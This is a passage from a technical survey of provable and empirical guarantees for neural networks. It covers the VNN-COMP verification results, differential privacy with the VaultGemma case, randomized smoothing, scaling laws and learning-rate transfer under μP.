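A counterexample gives the designers an exact situation to examine, though it does not mean the aircraft would collide. Random testing could easily miss such situations if they make up a tiny part of the range. A proof can establish that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in a given situation, but not that the recommended turn avoids the other aircraft, which depends on how both aircraft fly afterwards.

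### Certificates for systems that keep moving

To prove how a system behaves over time, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. The number is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

Suppose a car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, and its controller halves that distance at each step. Let $V(x)=|x|$, the first network in the worked example. After one step, $V$ is $|x|/2$, so it falls unless the car is already at the centre. Checking a single step is enough to show that the car will approach the centre over any number of steps.

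For harder systems, engineers train one network as the controller and another as the function $V$, then combine them with a model of the physics into a single network for the verifier. The competition includes 80 such problems for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The combined network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Each problem covers a ring of states in which $V$ lies between two values. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and found counterexamples to the other 12, and no other tool solved any.

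A related kind of certificate shows that a system stays safe, even if it never settles. It specifies a set of states that all satisfy the safety constraints. Every step from a state in the set ends in the set, so a system that starts there never leaves. In a benchmark of common control tasks with two to six state variables, α,β-CROWN confirmed 6 of 12 such certificates and refuted the other 6.

These results show that a proof can cover unlimited time if designers build the system with that proof in mind. The results also depend on the model of the physics. In the drone problem, that model is a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to the approximation. A real drone could move differently in a gust of wind or with a heavier load.

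### What current verifiers can handle

Seven tools completed VNN-COMP 2025. The organisers ran them on cloud computers of equal cost, and the developers had to commit to their tools' settings before seeing the final problems. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unsolved problem earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which made the maximum over the 16 main benchmarks 1,600. α,β-CROWN scored 1,567, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430, PyRAT with 1,228, CORA with 987, NNV with 796, nnenum with 740 and SobolBox with 593.

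The winner solved 2,575 of the 2,699 main problems, or 95 percent. That figure depends heavily on the choice of problems, since 1,080 of them involve classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows the winner's results on five benchmarks with networks of very different sizes. The vision transformer and VGG-16 benchmarks belong to a second group, which the organisers scored separately.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
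|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The vision transformers are tiny, yet over a third of their problems remained unsolved. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound. For example, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x\times x$ between −1 and 1, even though $x\times x$ is never negative. To make the task feasible, the benchmark's designers cut the transformers down to two and three layers and replaced one of their standard components.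 These networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The designers also removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack succeeded, so the winner's 62.5 percent is a share of only the difficult cases.

VGG-16, a well-known network from 2014, is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, yet the winner solved every problem on it. There were only 18 problems, and some allowed just one pixel to change, which fixes most of the network's ReLUs as either on or off.

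Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that robustness proofs were limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that could vary. They concluded that realistic systems would need statistical guarantees. Verifiers can now handle classifiers with millions of parameters when every pixel varies, if the changes are small enough. But these networks are still far smaller than the language models that companies now deploy.

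Developers can make networks easier to verify through certified training, in which the loss includes bounds on what the network could do across a range of inputs, so training also tightens those bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On small pictures of ten kinds of object, one network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly. For 66.0 percent of images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and stayed right when every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design was right on 57.2 percent of unaltered images, and the proof succeeded for 35.5 percent. Networks trained without regard to proofs exceed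 95 percent accuracy on the same pictures.

A wider network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4 percent, but the verifier proved its answer stable on only 60.3 percent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower one, so the lower figure doesn't show that the wider network was less robust. The share of images on which the answer is stable could be from 60.3 to 74.6 percent for the wider network and from 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the narrower one. Across all six networks, the verifier spent about 830 hours on images for which it reached no result.

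The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first again. A newcomer, vibecheck, came second; its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A deliberately simple tool that attacks the network and tries bound propagation, without any branching, placed ninth. The organisers also introduced a richer specification language that can express properties involving several networks or several runs of the same one, so a developer can now ask directly whether raising one input could ever lower the output.

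### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is software and can be wrong. One benchmark tests for such errors with problems that each have a hidden counterexample, which standard attacks tend to miss. Any reported proof on it is therefore false. In 2025 NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the 50 problems and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN, whose developers built the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

Tools that sample inputs gave wrong answers more often. SobolBox searches for violations near the highest and lowest outputs among its samples, and its developer calls its claims that no violation exists high-confidence but unsound. On the benchmark of small text classifiers, it made 795 such claims that were counted as correct under the strictest check of other tools' counterexamples. When the organisers allowed a rounding tolerance of one in a million, 382 of these were counted as wrong. The classifiers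 had only 30 inputs, so failing to find a violation was weak evidence that none existed, even in a fairly small space.

An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network once. For a claimed proof, users have to trust the verifier unless it also outputs the steps in a form that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have built verifiers that do this, and Kaulen and colleagues list requiring such output from every competitor as a long-term goal. Checkable proofs are needed more now that an AI system has written much of a leading tool.

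### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives the same stored value as 0.6. A requirement that such a sum not exceed 0.6 can therefore hold on one machine and fail on another, because the order of addition varies between machines.

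In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a specification on the machine where a tool found them but not on the organisers' machine, and the organisers published two rankings. Allowing a tolerance in the specification doesn't solve the problem, because a property may hold for every input in the exact range but fail just outside it. One tool's proof for the exact range and another's counterexample within the tolerance would then both be right.

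Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified range. Ladner and colleagues run each counterexample in the same fixed software environment. If the output violates the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the computation.

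A developer can largely avoid problems from rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than is needed. If the limit is 1 and the verifier proves that the output stays below 0.99, rounding errors of a millionth don't matter. PyRAT instead includes rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Neither approach helps if the property holds by only a tiny margin.

### Input ranges that are easy to write down

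Most robustness proofs cover a box around an input, in which each pixel may change by a small amount. Boxes are used because they are easy to specify and compute with. *Science of Safe AI* objects that real disturbances in images come from rain, fog or physical changes to the scene. These can put the picture far outside the box, and the box also contains many noise patterns that no camera would produce.

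Some benchmarks instead vary a physical cause of changes in the image. One tests object recognition by an indoor robot whose camera moves or turns slightly, with images computed from a detailed 3D scan. The winner solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the digits, so the verifier can vary the slant instead of the pixels. All 72 of its problems have been solved, but the proofs cover only slanted digits that the second network can draw.

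Other properties come from how the network will be used. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Besides stability under sensor noise, its specifications require the prediction to move in the right direction when the readings shift, and to stay within an expected range under given conditions. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 39 and finding a counterexample in 23. Engineers can write such specifications because they already know how a worn part should behave.

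### Attempts on language models

Researchers verifying language networks have mostly worked on small classifiers. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and co-authors verified transformers with up to three layers that judged whether a review was positive, allowing small changes to the numbers that represent one or two of the review's words. A year later Gregory Bonaert and co-authors verified classifiers of this kind on sentences in which every word could be replaced by a synonym.

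The text benchmark in VNN-COMP addresses two safety problems. One of its networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters where the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is one. The other problem concerns medical questions. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the network being verified, which has about 4,000 parameters, classifies them. To define the input ranges, the benchmark's designers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each sentence, converted them in the same way, and took the smallest box containing the results. The specification requires the network to give every point in the box the same label as the original sentence.

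α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 cases and refuted 647. Neither result carries over directly to real sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger model that produces the numbers. The designers suggest that verified classifiers could serve as filters in front of bigger systems, which would at least make the filter's behaviour on a given range certain.

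None of the 25 benchmarks of 2025 contains a model that writes text. The smallest LLaMA2 model has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer that verifiers already struggle with. The set of inputs is also harder to describe, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ prompts of 50 tokens, and these don't form a small box around a single input. No one can yet write a condition such as "gives no dangerous advice" as a formula over the outputs. Researchers can get guarantees for larger networks by adding random noise to the inputs, but those guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

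## Guarantees obtained by adding noise

A verifier has to analyse the finished network, which soon becomes infeasible as networks grow. For some properties, developers can avoid that analysis by adding random noise at a fixed step in training or use. The proof that the property holds then depends on the noise distribution, which the developer chose, and applies to a network of any size. In differential privacy, noise added during training limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. In randomized smoothing, noise added to the inputs of a finished model limits how easily a small change to an input can change the model's answer. Both methods make the model less accurate.

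### What differential privacy promises

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a serious problem if the text includes someone's medical record. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed differential privacy in 2006 as a way to limit such leaks. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two data sets that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

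$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)+\delta$$

Leaving $\delta$ aside, this guarantee limits how much anyone can learn about whether a record was in the data. With $\varepsilon=2$, seeing the model can change an observer's odds by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. An observer who was 50 percent sure can become at most 88 percent sure, and one who started at 1 percent can reach at most 7 percent.

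The term $\delta$ allows for rare results that reveal more than $\varepsilon$ alone would permit. It must be small, because publishing one of $n$ records in full, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of keeping $\delta$ well below $1/n$.

This worst-case guarantee holds for every record and every observer, whatever the observer already knows. It doesn't depend on the deployment distribution, so a change in how people use the model can't invalidate it. It also applies to anything computed from the private model without going back to the training data. A company can therefore publish the parameters or train the model further on other data.

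Differential privacy doesn't hide general patterns in the data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, a modification of ordinary gradient descent that Martín Abadi and co-authors published in 2016.

1. Choose a random batch of about $B$ examples and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each.
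2. Shorten every gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, keeping its direction. With $C=1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No example can now contribute more than $C$ to the sum, however unusual it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each coordinate, and divide by $B$:

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

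4. Update the parameters with $\tilde g$ in place of the true gradient, and repeat.
5. Calculate $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole run from the noise, the batch size, the number of examples and the number of steps.

The last step is necessary because every update reveals a little more. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each update gives a valid but needlessly high total, so developers use programs called privacy accountants to calculate tighter totals. These programs also take into account that an observer doesn't know which batches included a given record.

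That uncertainty greatly lowers $\varepsilon$. Google trained its private language model VaultGemma with $\sigma=0.614$. If an observer knew that a record was in a particular batch, that single step would have an $\varepsilon$ of about 11 at the model's stated $\delta$. The whole run of 100,000 steps has an $\varepsilon$ of only 2, because each record is used in about four steps on average and an observer doesn't know which ones.

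Private training needs very large batches. The noise added to the sum of the gradients stays the same size however many examples contribute, so dividing by a larger batch size $B$ leaves less noise in the average. VaultGemma used about 518,000 examples per batch. With a billion parameters and $C=1$, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 0.04, while the gradient itself has a length of at most 1. With a batch of 1,024 and the same $\sigma$, the noise would have a length of about 19.

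Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured this effect in a small image classifier with $\varepsilon=4$. The gradient was 6 percent as long as the noise with 256 images per batch and 175 percent as long with 4,096. Even so, the best network they trained privately from scratch labelled only 50.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Other groups have reached higher accuracy with more elaborate private training, but still less than ordinary training, which exceeds 95 percent.

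Larger networks make the problem worse. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show that the noise in a layer's update, measured by its largest effect on any input, grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the clipped gradient does not. Developers usually tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one using a known rule, but that rule fails under privacy noise. Wang, Bu and Zhang propose a corrected rule, which they tested on architectures up to GPT-2.

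### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. It was trained with differential privacy from the first step, with $\varepsilon\le 2.0$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). At the time it was the largest open model trained this way.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Some documents appear in the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven identical sequences, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is seven times as high, so an observer's odds could change by a factor of $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million, which is no practical protection. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a person whose details appear on many web pages. The announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) says that protection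 per user would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom.

The value of $\delta$ is also slightly above $1/n$, because the data set's 13 trillion tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences. This is less worrying than in the example of the published record, because DP-SGD never reveals a record outright and the same noise also guarantees a smaller $\delta$ at a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$.

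The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that the loss in quality is equivalent to roughly five years of progress. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older training data and methods rather than from privacy.

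Private training reduces a model's knowledge of trivia most, because the model can't depend much on any single sequence and so can't learn a fact that appears in only one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models tend to state something false in such cases. They had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On scientific topics the average was 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.3 percent for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data, though that model has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although it was released before any of those articles existed.

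Ramesh and colleagues also trained small models on invented facts. At an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, a pretrained GPT-2 learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. VaultGemma learned some facts despite a stricter $\varepsilon$, so this threshold probably depends on the amount of data and the batch size. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand private records is closer to this small experiment than to VaultGemma's training.

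VaultGemma's privacy theorem allows a single training sequence to make an output up to 7.4 times as likely. This is a weaker guarantee than Sinha and McKenna's statement that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence. Google also tested the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. VaultGemma never reproduced the original continuation, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. The theorem covers every training sequence but permits some leakage, and the test suggests that the actual leakage is much smaller than the theorem permits, at least when measured this way.

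Researchers have since applied private training to larger models, but not to all of their training data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters with $\varepsilon=0.5$. Its guarantee protects only the preference data (people's judgments of which of two answers is better), not the text the model first learned from. In *FlashDP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran private training on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model at 90 percent of normal speed, so computing a separate gradient for each example need not be the obstacle at that size. They were testing speed and did not release a private model. In their June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of privacy at production scale.

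In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best model size for a given computing budget is typically at least ten times smaller with differentially private training than without it. In some settings, extra computation hardly improved the model unless the developer also had more data or accepted a higher $\varepsilon$.

### Audits of private training

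The proof covers the algorithm, and a program may not implement it correctly. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such an error, because a program that adds too little noise produces a more accurate model. Auditors can instead test the privacy claim itself. They train many models, some with a chosen record and some without it, and try to tell from each finished model which kind it is. If their method wrongly reports the record in a share $f$ of the models trained without it, differential privacy limits how often it can correctly report the record to

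$$e^{\varepsilon}f+\delta$$

Suppose a developer claims $\varepsilon=0.21$ and the auditors' false-alarm rate is 0.2 percent. If the claim is true, the auditors should detect the record in at most about 0.25 percent of the models trained with it. If they detect it in 4 percent, that is 20 times the false-alarm rate, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 3, so the claim is false unless the auditors were very lucky.

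Florian Tramèr and co-authors audited the published code of a new private training method in 2022. The method's designers claimed $\varepsilon=0.21$ for a classifier of handwritten digits. The audit showed that the true value was at least 2.79, with a chance of error below one in a billion.

Privacy accounting can also be wrong if it doesn't match how the training program selected its batches. The accounting commonly relies on the assumption that each example enters each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the data once and work through it in order, which is faster. In 2024, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and co-authors found by auditing that models trained with shuffling can leak considerably more than their stated $\varepsilon$ allows. VaultGemma's developers began with simple uniform batches, then switched to random sampling and added padding or dropped examples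 to keep the batch size fixed.

Rounding can undermine these guarantees, as it can in verification. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the last digits of computer-generated noise could reveal the number the noise was supposed to hide.

An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't prove one, since a better detection method might find more leakage. Training thousands of models for an audit is also infeasible for large language models, so newer audits insert many test records into a single training run. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes auditing tools in JAX-Privacy, the library Google used for VaultGemma.

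### Randomized smoothing

In 2018 Mathias Lécuyer and co-authors noticed that the mathematics of differential privacy could protect a classifier against altered inputs. Noise that hides whether one record is in a data set can also hide a small change to a picture. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found the exact limit on the size of change that Gaussian noise can guarantee protection against.

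Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The answer is the label that the classifier returns most often. If the top label has a probability of at least $p$ on a noisy copy, with $p$ above one half, then no alteration of the original input shorter than

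$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is about 1.16.

To see why, suppose the label is "bus" and an attacker shifts the picture by a distance $r$. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The attacker gains most if the classifier says "bus" on exactly one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, since no other arrangement with the same $p$ loses as many votes. In that case the share of votes for "bus" falls to

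$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

This lower bound stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a shift of length 1 leaves "bus" with at least 63 percent of the votes. The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers or parameters, so it works for a network of any size.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by counting votes, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. To claim $p\ge 0.99$ with 99.9 percent confidence, the developer needs about 99,100 of 100,000 copies to agree. Even if all of them agree, the probability of another label could still be 7 in 100,000 by the zero-failure bound on tests, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take about 500 trillion copies.

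Adding more noise obscures the image for the classifier as well as for the attacker. On ImageNet, Cohen and co-authors achieved a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, meaning that for 49 percent of test images, the smoothed classifier's answer was correct and provably stayed correct under any alteration up to that length.

In the best-known improvement, from 2022, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise, and then passed it to an ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71 percent, without extra training of either network. It was about 54 percent at a radius of 1 and 13 percent at a radius of 3. DensePure, another method from the same year, cleans each copy in several steps. Its reported average gain over earlier results was 7 percentage points, but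 it needs even more computation.

Certification takes a lot of computation. The two networks in Carlini's method together have more than 800 million parameters, several times as many as the largest network in the verification competitions, and they have to process thousands of copies of each picture. This would probably be too slow for a service that needs an answer in a fraction of a second. Smoothing also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to about 83 percent at the lowest noise level and 60 percent at the highest.

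The certified alterations are also small. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about a third of a brightness level on a 255-level scale. Changing every value by two levels, as in some of the competition's problems, gives a length of about 3, and the certified accuracy at that length was 13 percent.

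### Proven and merely tested defences

Because of these drawbacks, most developers use defences that have no proof and test them against known attacks. These defences often appear better because the tests can cover larger alterations and the network keeps more of its accuracy, but the results may not hold against an attacker who knows the defence.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine unproven defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly, under the conditions the defences' designers had set. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and co-authors re-examined twelve recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

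These defences were not a random sample, and some tested defences do last. In the 2018 study, training a network on altered pictures worked as well as its designers claimed. But nobody could tell beforehand which defences would work. A reported failure rate covers only past attackers, and a new attacker is not a random draw from that group.

Once randomized smoothing has certified an answer, no later attack can change it by altering the input within the certified radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error and any bugs in the code. Like any robustness proof, though, the certificate doesn't cover larger changes or show that the original label was right.

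### Properties that noise cannot guarantee

Differential privacy and randomized smoothing both guarantee that a result changes little when its input changes slightly. Some other requirements have this form. For example, a bank might require that an applicant's score hardly changes when the reported income changes by a few dollars.

Harmlessness and honesty can't be defined as insensitivity to changes in the input. A chatbot that answered every question with the same dangerous instructions, or the same lie, would be perfectly insensitive to such changes. A good chatbot also has to be sensitive to some very small changes. For example, adding the word "not" to a question about whether two medicines are safe together may reverse the correct answer.

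Developers can prove a related guarantee for a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe, using erase-and-check, a procedure that Aounon Kumar and co-authors proposed in 2023. It makes many shortened versions of a request by removing different words, runs the filter on each one, and rejects the request if the filter labels any of them harmful. If the filter labels a harmful request correctly on its own, adding up to a set number of words can't get it through, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The proof doesn't define harm. The filter learned what counts as harmful from examples, and the developer still has to measure how often it is right.

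## Predicting a model's behaviour from how it is trained

Proofs cover only properties that someone can define precisely, and harmlessness isn't one of them. Researchers can also make predictions without proof, by measuring regularities across many training runs and extending them to runs that nobody has done yet. These empirical laws are average-case claims, and they mainly assume that the measured pattern will continue. They can be very accurate, and developers can use them to learn something about a large model before paying to train it. But they predict how well training will go much better than they predict what the finished model will do.

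### The scaling law

The best-known empirical law gives a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ in its training data:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind published this form in 2022 after training more than 400 models. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. Researchers fit the five constants, which have no theoretical derivation, to the losses of finished training runs.

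*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 240 of the original results from a published graph and refits the constants. It obtains $A=482.01$ and $\alpha=0.3478$ for the size penalty, $B=2085.43$ and $\beta=0.3658$ for the data penalty, and $E=1.8172$.

Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and co-authors built on their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty is 0.075, so its predicted loss is about 1.974 nats per token. A model with this loss gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 14 percent.

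A developer can also use the formula to decide how to divide a training budget between model size and data. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so the same budget could train a model four times as large on a quarter of the data. That model's predicted loss is 1.992, which is worse, and it would also cost more to run.

Such advice is sensitive to the fitted constants and can change widely even when the predicted loss barely does. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 also raised the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original confidence interval for one key exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and an interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. Without rounding, the original constants predict a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla,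 within 3 percent of the refitted value. But they imply that a model should be trained on roughly 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants imply about 20.

The law can also fail outside the range of the training runs used to fit it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) covers models trained much longer than is usual for their size. None of its fitted curves matched the results for the 150-million-parameter models.

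### How well loss can be forecast

The most impressive forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to forecast the final loss, and it later reported that the forecast was highly accurate. The published evidence is a graph, so outsiders cannot check most of the details.

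Forecasts of runs already under way are easier to check. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20 percent of each. Curve-fitting programs received only the numbers, while language models also received the settings, a description and parts of the code. They scored each forecast for skill, where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect.

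On smooth loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, meaning its typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. The best curve-fitting program scored 0.62, so knowing what the experiment was about added little. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, was harder to forecast. The best language model scored 0.43 on reward curves, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison. On sparsely recorded runs that the public had uploaded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31.

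No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, even though a failed run is more obvious than a subtle fault in a model's behaviour and shows up in the curve that the forecasters were trying to predict.

### A learning rate that carries over to larger models

Before training, a developer has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate $\eta$. Trying several values on the full model is too expensive when one run costs millions of dollars. Tuning on a small model is less expensive, but with the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

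A single unit in a layer shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of $n$ inputs, all about 1 in size, by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start at about $1/\sqrt n$ in size with random signs, so the products mostly cancel and the sum is about 1. Adam, a common training rule for language models, then changes every weight by roughly $\eta$. Each change pushes the sum in the direction that lowers the loss, so the changes don't cancel and the sum shifts by about $n\eta$.

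With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.0001, the sum changes by about 0.1 in one step. With 10,000 inputs it changes by about 1, which is as large as the sum itself. Dividing the learning rate by the width removes this effect. If $\eta_0$ works best at a small width $n_0$, the rate for hidden layers at width $n$ should be

$$\eta(n)=\eta_0\,\frac{n_0}{n}$$

This is the central rule of the maximal update parameterization, or μP, when developers train with Adam. μP also shrinks the weights of the output layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who introduced μP in 2021, studied networks as their width approaches infinity and found that every scaling that keeps training stable and lets the network learn leads to one of two outcomes. In one, the hidden layers stay almost as they were at the random start, and only the network's output changes noticeably. In the other, the hidden layers learn features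 of the data, which most tasks require. μP produces the second outcome in every layer.

In 2022 Yang, Hu and co-authors used μP to tune hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and apply them to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large training run. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues used a simplified form of μP to set the learning rate for models of up to 17 billion parameters (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025).

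This is the clearest case of theory replacing trial and error in the training of large models, because engineers calculate a number that they would otherwise have to search for. The calculation is still incomplete:

- *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate settles down as width grows, but only for linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that make real networks powerful.
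- *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that settling down eventually isn't enough. The best rate must do so quickly to be useful at realistic widths, and longer training makes this harder to guarantee.
- According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research indicates that the transfer works mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero.

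Adding a new component to training can also require new rules, as the noise in private training does. A well-chosen learning rate makes training cheaper and more stable, but it doesn't help the developer predict what the model will output.

### The edge of stability

Theorists have also largely explained a law about sharpness that others first found by measurement. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In the toy model that learns to multiply by three, the sharpness is 8, and each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the model's distance from the right parameter by $1-8\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.05, the distance shrinks by 40 percent per step. If the learning rate is above 0.25, the model overshoots by more each time and never settles. In general, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss is stable only while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$.

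In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found that the sharpness of typical networks rises during training until it reaches about this limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall over the long run. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness levels off near 200. A developer might instead have expected a network to stay well below the limit or to break down on reaching it.

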